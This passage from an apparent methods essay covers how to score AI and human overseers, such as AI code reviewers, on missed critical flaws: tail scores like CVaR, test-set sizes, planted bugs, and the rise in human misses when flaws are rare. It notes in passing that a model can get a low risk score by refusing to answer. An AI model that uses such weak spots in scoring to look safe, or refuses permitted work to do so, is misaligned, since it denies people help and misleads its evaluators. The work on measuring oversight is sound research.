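An author may also change the code without repairing the defect. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a program that should reject quantities of zero or less, but whose first repair rejects negative numbers and still accepts zero. In a test on artificial code histories, Alenezi treated a comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed. Of the cases in which the defect was still present, this rule wrongly marked 72.9% as resolved. The test used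 small programs built for the purpose, and OpenAI used a different measure, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this happens at OpenAI.

Above all, acceptance figures don't measure misses. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall only on issues that people had already identified, so flaws that everyone had missed could not count against the reviewer. They also report that fewer accepted changes needed bug fixes later, which is better evidence because it reflects what the reviewer let through. But they give no figure, and a rare critical flaw would barely change the number of fixes.

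### When a critical flaw justifies the noise

The argument for a reviewer that reports sparingly depends on a person having to read every report and being free to ignore it. The argument is much weaker when a second AI model can investigate each suspicion first, because a false alarm then uses some computing time and people see only the suspicions that survive. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar exception for training models to write code, where they prefer automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible and accept that these will be over-sensitive.

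Separate thresholds can also protect people's attention. A reviewer could report a minor defect only if it was fairly sure, but report a critical one at a much lower probability. Its overall precision might stay high, because most of its reports would still concern common defects. OpenAI's reviewer can already follow different instructions for different projects, and Trębacz argues that riskier code needs closer scrutiny. An experimenter can test this policy by calculating the total penalty for misses and false alarms separately for each severity level.

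An AI reviewer that doesn't report possible flaws is more dangerous if people check the code less carefully because of it. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed trusted AI review to clear up many defects, and said they focused on the overall design and worried less about the details. If the AI reviewer estimated a 10% chance of a critical flaw and didn't report it, these developers would be less likely to find the flaw than if they had no reviewer.

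A better overseer can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. When OpenAI let its reviewer read the whole codebase and run programs, the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. An experimenter comparing two overseers should therefore test each at several reporting thresholds. Otherwise, one may seem to miss more critical flaws just because it was told to report only what it was sure of.

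## Scoring by the worst missed defect

When defects are scored by weight or price, an overseer can make up for missing a critical defect by catching enough minor ones. To rule this out, experimenters can change how the score combines misses instead of raising the critical weight again.

The scores below start from the loss on each output, which is the total weight, at 1:5:25, of the defects that the overseer missed in it. In the running example, neither overseer misses more than one defect in any output, so the 100 outputs divide up as follows:

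| Loss on the output | 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of outputs for A | 62 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Number of outputs for B | 4 | 80 | 15 | 1 |

The mean loss per output is 2.70 points for A and 1.80 for B.

### The worst miss in each output

One option is to count only the most serious miss in each output:

loss on an output = largest weight among the defects missed in it

When only the worst missed defect counts, an output with six missed major defects has a loss of 5 instead of 30, so it no longer scores worse than an output with one missed critical defect. A's and B's losses stay the same because neither missed more than one defect in any output.

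This rule works well when several defects have the same cause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for Condition of Food Containers*, which sets out how American inspectors check packaged food, has a similar rule for cans. If a can leaks and the leak has made it rust, the inspector records the leak, a critical defect, but not the rust, a major one. If a can has a dent and a badly glued label, which have separate causes, the inspector records both. Experimenters who count only the worst miss in each output lose that distinction, so an overseer that misses one major defect could miss five unrelated ones in the same output without a further penalty.

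A cap goes further and removes all credit for an output in which the overseer missed a critical defect. Suppose each output is worth 100 points:

score = 0 if the overseer missed a critical defect, otherwise 100 − total weight of the missed defects

Without the cap, A averages 97.3 points and B 98.2. With it, A averages 91.3 and B 97.45. An overseer's other finds in an output can no longer make up for a critical miss there, but finds in other outputs still can. A critical miss now loses the overseer 100 points, as much as 100 minor misses in other outputs would. In this example, the cap has the same effect as raising the critical weight from 25 to 100. It also means that after the first critical miss in an output, further misses there don't lower the score, even critical ones.

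### Critical misses first

A simpler score is the share of outputs with a critical miss:

share = outputs with at least one missed critical defect ÷ all outputs

The share of all outputs in which the overseer missed a critical defect is 8% for A and 1% for B. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends on how common critical defects are. If the experimenters added 900 outputs without one, the shares would fall to 0.8% and 0.1%, although neither overseer had improved. The critical miss rates would stay at 80% and 10%.

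The share also leaves out every minor and major miss. A priority ranking orders overseers by how many critical defects they missed, fewest first, and uses the weighted loss from other defects only to break ties. B ranks first because it missed one critical defect and A missed eight.

A priority ranking is equivalent to a weighted sum with a very large critical weight. The minor and major defects together weigh 200 + 450 = 650 points, so any critical weight above 650 gives the same order. An overseer that missed only one critical defect would rank below one that found all ten critical defects but none of the other 290. With only ten critical defects, a single lucky find could also decide the ranking.

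### Precedents in inspection and examinations

Food inspectors use separate limits so that having few minor defects cannot make up for critical ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they accept a batch of containers only if a sample stays within the limits for critical defects, major defects and total defects.

One plan in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sampling plans for normal condition of container inspection, Tables I and I-A* sets a sample of 84 containers for a batch of up to 6,000. If the inspection takes place before shipment, the sample may contain no critical defects, at most three major ones and at most nine defects in total. For a batch of more than 36,000, the sample is 500 containers and may contain up to three critical defects. The rule therefore limits the rate of critical defects. If the limit were zero for every sample size, inspecting more containers would make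 a batch more likely to fail.

The same problem arises with overseers. Both A and B would fail a test that allowed no critical misses. With a limit of one critical miss per 100 outputs, B would pass and A would fail.

Clinical examiners can require candidates to get certain steps right. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a test for health workers in Nigeria who were learning to provide hormonal contraceptive coils. Examiners used a 62-item checklist, and trainees had to get every critical step right and at least 80% of the non-critical steps. A trainee who made one critical mistake failed that part of the test, but could get more training and try again.

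Rules of this kind do not always change the results. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes a surgical examination with eight parts, in which nine of 13 trainees reached the overall pass mark. The same nine passed under a stricter rule that also required passing at least half of the parts. But only one trainee passed all eight parts, so a rule requiring all eight would have failed the other 12.

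### From the average to the maximum

The most extreme tail score is the maximum, the largest loss on any output in the test. It is 25 for both A and B, so it does not distinguish an overseer that missed eight critical defects from one that missed one.

A larger test makes this problem worse. If B has a 10% chance of missing each critical defect, and the misses are independent, it has a 65% chance of missing at least one out of ten. With 100 critical defects, it would almost certainly miss at least one. As the test grows, every imperfect overseer will reach the top of the scale.

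A test can also understate the worst failure in use, because it may not contain the rarest failures. Extrapolating from the test results does not always solve this. A method by Jones and colleagues (2025) scores how close a model comes to failing on each test prompt, fits a line to the highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied this method to real prompts marked as toxic, and for all 11 models tested, the method underestimated the highest probability of a response beginning with an offensive word.

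CVaR, the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases, is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. If the outputs are in order from the largest loss L₁ to the smallest, and k is the number of outputs in the chosen fraction:

CVaR = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ) ÷ k

The worst 5% of 100 outputs is five outputs, so k = 5. Overseer A missed a critical defect in each of its five worst outputs, for a loss of 25 each, so its CVaR is 25. Overseer B has one loss of 25 and four losses of 5, so its CVaR is 45 ÷ 5 = 9.

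In smaller tests, CVaR depends on how a fraction of an output is counted. The worst 5% of 50 outputs, for example, is 2.5 outputs. *RiSE-Drive* (2026), a system that ranks possible paths for a self-driving car, rounds such numbers up, which would give three outputs here. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) would instead count the third output at half weight. If the three largest losses are 25, 5 and 1, rounding up gives a CVaR of 10.3 and half weight gives 12.2.

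*RiSE-Drive* also combines the mean with CVaR, so that performance outside the tail still counts. Without its separate penalty for unstable results, and with losses in place of its scores, the formula is

combined loss = (1 − λ) × mean loss + λ × CVaR

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, A scores 13.85 and B 5.40.

Unlike CVaR, a percentile does not measure how bad the worst cases are. The 95th percentile of B's losses is 5 points, and it would still be 5 if B's critical miss had a loss of a million points instead of 25. B's CVaR would rise from 9 to 200,004.

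In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) found that this difference matters in practice. They had Claude Opus 5 write rules for deciding which requests a GPU should process, and compared each rule with serving requests in order of arrival. Rules optimised for average performance did 29.8% better on average, but 9.2% worse over the worst 5% of request streams. Rules optimised for the 95th percentile and rules optimised for CVaR both did 12.3% better on average. Over the worst 5% of streams, the percentile rules did 4.1% better and the CVaR rules 6.0% better.

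They applied CVaR to the difference between two methods on the same task, because even a good method can have a high loss on a difficult task. Experimenters can compare overseers in the same way. Suppose the critical defect that B missed is among the eight that A missed. Replacing A with B would then add at most 5 points of loss to any output, while replacing B with A would add at least 20 points to seven outputs.

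CVaR is never lower than the mean loss, so an upper limit on CVaR also limits the mean. Karimi and colleagues use this to check average and tail performance together. If switching methods reduces the loss even in the worst 5% of differences, it must also reduce the average loss.

A power mean is another way to move gradually from the average to the maximum. It raises each loss to a power p, averages the results and takes the pth root:

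power mean = (average of Lᵖ)^(1/p)

This is the ordinary mean when p is 1, and it approaches the maximum as p grows. The exponent has no obvious practical meaning, so readers can judge a set of weights more easily. When no output contains more than one miss, setting p to 2 ranks overseers exactly as a weighted sum with weights of 1:25:625 would.

For the running example, the scores are:

| Score | A | B |
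|---|---:|---:|
| Mean loss per output | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| Average capped score (higher is better) | 91.3 | 97.45 |
| Share of outputs with a critical miss | 8% | 1% |
| Place in the priority ranking | Second | First |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 25 | 9 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 7.26 | 3.29 |
| Power mean, p = 10 | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Maximum | 25 | 25 |

B leads on every score except the maximum, where the two tie. It already led on the mean at these weights, so the tail scores change only the size of its lead.

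### CVaR in a test of language models

The same happened, with one exception, when *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and the researchers converted these ratings into four harm scores from 0 to 1.

To combine the judges' scores, they used a formula that gives a result between the average and the maximum. If two judges scored an answer 0 and the third scored it 1, the combined score would be 0.78 instead of the average of 0.33. They then combined the four types of harm, h₁ to h₄, into one risk score for the answer. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents infinite values, it is

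risk = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄)

Each term grows without limit as a harm score approaches 1, so it can still distinguish a very harmful answer from a harmful one. Each model's main score was CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts.

Ranking by CVaR instead of the mean changed the order of only one pair out of 55. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50). Their confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so even this swap is weak evidence that the rankings really differ.

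Abhishek and colleagues make stronger claims than their results support. They write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their main results contain no such pair. Wherever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. The two models in their "decision flip" example, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, are seventh and eighth in both rankings, so their order doesn't flip.

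Other choices had at least as much effect as the switch to CVaR. Using the worst 10% or the worst 2.5% of prompts instead of the worst 5% also reversed one pair, and leaving out either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reversed three pairs. The study therefore gives no strong reason to expect CVaR to produce a different ranking, although it tested models' answers, not their ability to find flaws.

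CVaR could still be useful for setting a limit. The researchers recommend excluding models whose CVaR is too high and grouping the rest into tiers, because the test could distinguish the models in only 44 of the 55 pairs with 95% confidence. With a limit of 3.6, for example, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would qualify. The experimenters would have to justify that limit separately, because the risk scores do not measure real-world harm.

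### How large the tail should be

If the chosen tail is too large, CVaR gives the same ranking as the mean. Bourigault and colleagues prove this for cases in which failures are rarer than the tail fraction. Let X be the result of a run, x* the best possible result and α the tail fraction. If the probability of a result below x* is less than α, then

CVaR = (mean of X − (1 − α) × x*) ÷ α

For losses, the best possible result is zero and the formula becomes

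CVaR = mean loss ÷ α

This is because the worst fraction then contains every output with a loss, and perfect outputs make up the rest. Dividing every overseer's mean by the same α does not change how they rank.

Suppose two overseers each check 1,000 outputs. One misses a single critical defect, for a total loss of 25. The other misses six major defects in six different outputs, for a total loss of 30. The worst 5% is 50 outputs, which include all the misses, so the CVaRs are 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 and 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. The overseer that missed the critical defect scores better, as it does on the mean. Over the worst 0.2%, or two outputs, the CVaRs are 12.5 and 5, so that overseer scores worse.

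A tail of 5% may therefore be too large for good overseers, which rarely miss anything. But a very small tail runs into the same problem as the maximum, as the running example shows:

| Worst fraction | CVaR for A | CVaR for B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 25 | 25 |
| 5% | 25 | 9 |
| 10% | 21 | 7 |
| 20% | 12.6 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 2.70 | 1.80 |

At 1%, each overseer's tail consists of one critical miss. For CVaR to separate overseers by their critical misses, the tail must be larger than the share of outputs in which the best overseer misses a critical defect, but smaller than the share in which overseers miss any defect. Experimenters can estimate both shares in a small pilot test and set the tail size before the main test. If no tail size fits between them, the share of outputs with a critical miss is a better score.

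The results of Abhishek and colleagues suggest that CVaR may get closer to a fixed multiple of the mean as systems improve. Their published figures imply that the worst 5% of prompts account for about 19% of the total risk score for Llama 3.1 405B, which had the highest mean, and about 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest. If that share reached 100%, CVaR would be 20 times the mean.

Bourigault and colleagues found practical effects of the same relationship when they studied how to allocate a limited number of model calls to estimate CVaR. On financial questions, where failures were often rare, a sampling method aimed at the tail was less accurate than a similar one aimed at the mean in 15 of 16 settings and more accurate in none. On multiple-choice questions, where failures were more frequent and confident mistakes were heavily penalized, the tail method was more accurate in 23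 of 24 settings. These experiments compared ways of estimating one system's CVaR and did not test how to rank different systems.

### Objections to tail scores

Tail scores leave out much of what a test has measured. B's CVaR over the worst 5% depends on only five outputs. It would be 9 whether B had missed four major defects or all 90, provided that no output contained two misses. A developer could therefore greatly improve B's detection of major defects without changing the score. Reporting the mean loss alongside CVaR would show the improvement.

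A score based on few outputs also depends heavily on their labels. If raters relabelled B's missed critical defect as major, its CVaR would fall 44%, from 9 to 5, while its mean loss would fall 11%, from 1.80 to 1.60. B's maximum loss would fall from 25 to 5, so the maximum would then separate the two overseers. If raters instead relabelled one of B's missed major defects as critical, B's CVaR would rise from 9 to 13. Experimenters who calculate critical recall under both strict and lenient labels should therefore do the same for tail scores.

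The maximum is especially sensitive to unusual cases. Karimi and colleagues tested rules optimised against the largest failure found on small problems. On one packing task, these rules did worse than the baseline in 11% of larger problems, compared with 0.08% for rules optimised with CVaR. On a network traffic task, both sets of rules performed about equally well. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the maximum, because the CVaR rules were also optimised on a wider range of problems.

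Tail scores can reward excessive caution too. Abhishek and colleagues warn that a model can get a low risk score by refusing to answer. The overseer that reports everything likewise gets the best possible result on all the scores above, unless experimenters include false alarms in the loss on each output. At 0.5 points each, its 5,000 false alarms would add 25 points to the loss on every output if spread evenly. Its CVaR would then be 25, the same as A's without false alarms.

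Caution made average performance worse in the GPU task, but in two other tasks Karimi and colleagues found that the CVaR rules' average improvement was 14% and 66% larger than that of rules optimised for the mean.

### When a weighted sum serves better

A weighted sum is the better score when harms add up and experimenters can reasonably estimate their size. If each missed major defect in the clinic's program makes another patient miss an appointment, the total matters more than the worst single case. A weighted sum also reflects improvements at every severity level, which helps developers compare versions of the same overseer.

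Rules that allow no offsetting can still account for repeated small faults. According to *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate in the British driving test passes with up to 15 minor faults but fails after a single serious or dangerous one. But repeating the same minor fault can make it a serious one. An oversight experiment could likewise treat repeated misses of the same major defect as a critical miss, if the experimenters set the number of repetitions in advance.

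Experimenters can also use a limit on critical misses to decide which overseers are acceptable, then a weighted sum to choose between them. If they allowed critical misses in at most 2% of outputs, A would fail and B would pass. They could then compare B's weighted sum, including its 150 false alarms, with those of the other overseers that passed.

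## Building a test set that can measure critical misses

The running example contains only ten critical defects, so an overseer that caught all ten could still miss about a quarter of critical defects in real use. To show with 95% confidence that an overseer misses fewer than 1%, experimenters need at least 299 critical defects, and the overseer has to catch every one.

### How many critical defects a test needs

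Both figures come from one formula. If an overseer misses each critical defect with probability p, and its misses are independent, its chance of catching all n defects is (1 − p)ⁿ. The test can rule out any miss rate that would make a perfect result less than 5% likely. The highest rate it cannot rule out is therefore the one at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With ten defects, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so p is 25.9%. To find how many defects a given limit requires, we solve for n instead:

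n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, this is 2.996 ÷ 0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. For large tests, the limit is close to 3 ÷ n. The limits are one-sided because the experimenters only want to know how high the miss rate could be.

A single miss makes the test much larger. The table gives the number of critical defects needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below a given limit:

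| Limit on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

By this standard, even good benchmarks are small. DoorDash's set of real code changes contains 40 critical defects, so a reviewer that found them all could still have a true miss rate as high as 7.2%.

The defects also have to differ from one another. Dissanayake and colleagues collected 71 attempts at silent defects, but across only six programming tasks. Participants resolved the defect in 8% of attempts at the hardest task and 75% at the easiest. Recruiting more participants would have measured those six defects more precisely but added little information about other defects.

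### Comparing two overseers on the same outputs

Comparing two overseers can take fewer defects than showing that one overseer's miss rate is below a fixed limit. Overseer A missed eight of ten critical defects, so its true miss rate is at least 49% with 95% confidence. Overseer B missed one of the ten, so its rate is at most 39% with the same confidence. Ten defects are enough to distinguish these two overseers because their miss rates differ so much.

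For closer comparisons, experimenters should give both overseers the same outputs and look at the defects that only one of them found, because defects that both found or both missed don't help to decide which is better. If the overseers were equally good, each remaining defect would be equally likely to have been found by either one. In the version of the example where A also missed the defect that B missed, B alone found seven critical defects and A alone found none. The chance of all seven favouring B would be 1 in 128, or 0.8%, if the two were equally good.

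At least five such defects, all favouring the same overseer, are needed to bring that chance below 5%. If two overseers differ on one critical defect in 20, a test needs about 100 critical defects to contain five on which they differ.

Pairing also helps when people grade the overseers' reports. McAleese and colleagues showed raters four critiques of the same program side by side, because people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate ones. The raters were not told who or what had written each critique.

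The formulas above assume independent misses, but an overseer that misunderstands a program may miss every defect in it. If a test has 300 critical defects, three in each output, and misses within an output have a correlation of 0.5, the test is about as informative as one with 150 independent defects.

Experimenters can allow for this by resampling whole outputs. From a test of 100 outputs, a computer draws 100 at random, putting each one back each time, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the defects in an output together and calculates the difference between the overseers' scores. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval. Recchia and colleagues also resampled in groups, because many of the sentences in their data belonged to answers to the same question.

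Resampling works badly when there are very few misses. The output with B's one critical miss is absent from 37% of the draws, so B's critical miss rate in those draws is zero. If an overseer has no critical misses, its rate is zero in every draw, and the interval runs from zero to zero. In that case, experimenters should use the formula for p, counting outputs instead of defects if several defects share an output.

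### Planting critical flaws

Planting critical flaws saves experimenters from having to find natural ones. If one output in 1,000 has a critical flaw, they would have to search about 299,000 outputs to collect 299 flawed ones, and they would need somebody able to recognise each flaw.

OpenAI's study of CriticGPT, an AI model trained to criticise code, shows how to do this, although its GPT-4-era models are now old. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT. The programmers explained each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot.

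Raters then judged separately whether each critique pointed out the planted bug and whether it missed any "clear and severe problems". They agreed with each other much more often on the first question than on the second. Asking about severe omissions can reveal problems other than the planted bugs, but the answers are less reliable.

The team compared the planted bugs with natural bugs from ChatGPT's training data. The planted bugs were more severe on average, and human reviewers had more difficulty writing a critique that covered everything serious. But a person had already noticed and clearly described each natural bug, so the comparison doesn't show how planted bugs differ from the natural bugs that nobody notices, which matter most in an oversight experiment.

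Two other results show why a good score on planted bugs may not carry over to natural ones. CriticGPT's training data consisted mostly of code with planted bugs, and the model learned to leave out of its critiques many types of error that were rare among those bugs. In a separate test, people had 20 minutes to decide which of two AI-written solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The bugs in those solutions were natural, and the team had generated many solutions per problem to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart.

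If planting a flaw also leaves the edited passage in a different style from the rest, an overseer might recognise the edit without understanding the flaw. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training AI models to tell edited code from unedited code. This was difficult for small models, so the edits had no obvious sign of planting.

### Expert-annotated flaws and newer datasets

FindTheFlaws, the collection by Recchia and colleagues, contains both natural and planted flaws. The errors in its medical part are GPT-4's own. Two clinicians reviewed the model's answers to 319 exam questions and spent a median of 29 minutes on each. Neither clinician chose the official answer for 97 questions, so the researchers marked those questions as unreliable and left them out of the main results.

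In the science part, GPT-4 wrote a first draft of each flawed solution. Experts, most of them with doctorates, then revised or rewrote most of the drafts so that the error would fool a non-expert. They also recorded the step with the first mistake. This takes more work than letting a model plant a flaw on its own, but an expert has confirmed each flaw and its location.

On the same questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but clearly worse at naming the error. A test of critical recall should give credit only for naming the error, because a person who hears only that something is wrong may fix the wrong thing.

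The way researchers choose flaws can make a comparison unfair. Recchia and colleagues kept 325 faulty programs that GPT-4 had failed to recognise as faulty, and GPT-4 had answered about 80% of their medical questions wrongly. Such sets are useful for testing other overseers on difficult cases. But GPT-4's miss rate on the programs would be a poor measure of how often it misses flaws in general, because the programs were chosen for its failures.

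Newer datasets include the AI-planted flaws of Ebadian and colleagues, which are easy to produce in large numbers. DoorDash's natural defects and NOHARM's medical actions have severity labels, and a benchmark for AI peer review also grades its planted errors by severity.

Because no single source has every advantage, a practical test could combine a large planted set, which provides enough critical flaws, with a smaller natural set. If the overseers rank differently on the two sets, the planted flaws are a poor substitute for the natural ones.

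### Correcting for too many critical flaws

Critical flaws are far more common in a test set with hundreds of them than in ordinary work. This can make an overseer's warnings look much more reliable than they would be in practice. It doesn't by itself change critical recall, which depends only on the flawed outputs.

Take an overseer with a critical recall of 90% that also raises a false alarm on 5% of outputs without a critical flaw. In a test where half of 600 outputs have a critical flaw, it catches 270 flaws and raises 15 false alarms, so 94.7% of its alarms are real. In use, where one output in 1,000 is flawed, 100,000 outputs would give these results:

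| | Outputs | Alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| With a critical flaw | 100 | 90 |
| Without a critical flaw | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. The overseer may still be worth having if a critical flaw does enough damage, but a company that expected 19 of every 20 alarms to be real would be badly unprepared to check them all.

To correct the test results, experimenters multiply the count in each group by

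weight = share of the group in real work ÷ share of the group in the test

Each flawed output gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, and each of the others gets 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998. The 270 real alarms then count as 0.54 and the 15 false ones as 29.97, which again gives a precision of 1.8%.

The same method can correct for a test whose mix of critical flaws differs from that in real work. Suppose half the critical flaws in a test expose private data and half destroy it, but in real work nine out of ten expose it. An overseer that catches 95% of the first kind and 60% of the second has an average recall of 77.5% in the test and 91.5% after reweighting. Experimenters should also publish the recall for each kind, because the mix in real work may change.

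Reweighting makes some results much noisier. If the test had only three flaws of the common kind, those three would determine 90% of the corrected score. Experimenters also need enough clean outputs. For half of this overseer's alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. Showing a rate that low takes about 3,300 clean outputs with no false alarms.

The weights depend on how common critical flaws are in real work, which experimenters may know only roughly. If one output in 10,000 were flawed instead of one in 1,000, only about 0.2% of the alarms would be real. Experimenters can repeat the calculation for several plausible frequencies.

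### People miss more flaws when flaws are rare

Reweighting assumes that an overseer behaves the same way in the test as in real work, which is doubtful for people. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching images for a target miss it much more often when it seldom appears. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate in that study rose from 7% when half of the images contained a target to 30% when 1% did.

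The best evidence that this also affects experts at work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms of 50 women with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, using invented names. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, so half the cases they saw there had cancer.

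The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. They also point out that a perfect comparison is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

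If a similar gap exists for overseers of AI work, a test full of critical flaws overstates how well people catch them. A team that misses 12% of critical flaws in such a test might miss 30% in actual use.

Later work found the effect in several other groups, including newly trained airport screeners (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). The rarity of each kind of target also seems to matter. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, studied a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also got less practice with the rarest items, so some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity.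 Either way, making one kind of critical flaw common in a test of overseers won't show how well people notice another kind that they almost never see.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) argued that people get used to answering "no target" and respond too fast, and that such misses are easy to reduce. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes how people become more reluctant to report a target and give up the search sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and attributes most misses to wandering attention.

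The choice of score depends on why people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. If they only become more reluctant to report, they will also raise fewer false alarms, so a test with many flaws will exaggerate both their recall and their false-alarm rate. Asking overseers how confident they are would help to show whether they saw a rare flaw but decided not to report it, though it won't reveal a flaw they missed because they had stopped looking.

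These experiments used images, and reading a program or an argument is a different task. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives a small hint of a similar effect in AI oversight. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 attempts came from only six people, and across the whole study an earlier obvious failure made no difference.

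An AI model that checks each output in a new session has no access to the earlier ones, so there is no obvious reason for a long run of clean outputs to make it less attentive. Its instructions or training can still lead it to expect more or fewer flaws. Experimenters can check this by mixing the same flawed outputs into sets with different numbers of clean ones.

For people, the closest equivalent of the mammogram study is to plant flaws in their normal work, rarely enough that they don't expect them, and to stop each flawed output before anyone uses it. This is slow. If 1% of outputs contain a planted flaw, testing 299 flaws would take 29,900 reviews. A faster plan is to measure the overseers on a large test with many flaws, then check a few dozen of the same flaws in normal work. Each of those flaws should go to people who didn't see it in the test.

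Planted flaws can also change how people work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only one of the remedies Wolfe and colleagues had tried, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* had more success scattering known targets among ordinary searches, again with feedback, but the benefit was limited for kinds of target that the probes didn't include. Telling overseers about each planted flaw they missed may therefore turn the test into training. That is useful for safety, but the results will then apply only to overseers who keep getting such feedback.

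### Flaws that nobody recorded

As with DoorDash's benchmark, if a critical flaw is missing from the list of reference defects, overlooking it cannot count as a miss for any overseer. An overseer that reports the flaw may even lose points, because the report matches nothing on the list and counts as a false alarm.

McAleese and colleagues found signs that such flaws are common. They asked CriticGPT to criticise ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it claimed to have found a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of those cases, the person agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second reviewers who checked "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating to only 6%.

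The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had claimed to find a problem. The critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers to accept problems that weren't real. Still, the reviewers who produced the 6% figure saw no critiques.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by having experts examine every report that matches no reference defect, without knowing which overseer made it. The experimenters then add each confirmed flaw to the list and score all the overseers again. This makes the false-alarm count fairer, but it doesn't reveal the flaws that every overseer missed.

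Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, can give a rough estimate of those. Two reviewers search the same outputs independently. The first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found m of the first reviewer's n₁ flaws, so their recall is about m ÷ n₁. If that is also their recall for all the flaws, the total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

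If one reviewer finds eight critical flaws and the other finds six, with four in common, they have found ten different flaws. The estimated total is 12, so two are probably still undiscovered. An overseer that found nine of the ten known flaws would have a recall between 75% and 92%, depending on how many of those two it also found.

A similar calculation works for the surgical arguments in FindTheFlaws. Both reviewers objected to 598 of the 2,383 sentences, and only one of them objected to another 479. If each reviewer made half of those 479 objections, the formula gives an estimate of about 96 flawed sentences that both overlooked. An unequal split would give a lower estimate.

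This estimate could be too high or too low. It treats every objection as correct, but Recchia and colleagues classed a sentence as ambiguous if only one reviewer objected. If some of those objections were mistaken, the estimate is too high. The reviewers were also not fully independent, because the first reviewer was allowed to see the second's conclusions for five of the 55 questions.

Reviewers' shared blind spots are a bigger problem for critical flaws. Suppose two reviewers each have an 80% chance of finding each of ten easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds nine flaws, and 6.5 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 9 × 9 ÷ 6.5, or about 12.5, but there are 20. The estimate is too low because the same flaws are hard for both reviewers.

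Reviewers who work differently are less likely to miss the same flaws. An expert could read a program while a second person attacks it and an AI model writes tests for it. Experimenters can also plant critical flaws before the review and count how many the reviewers find. If they miss several, their list of natural flaws is probably incomplete too.

### Looking for rare failures by targeted sampling

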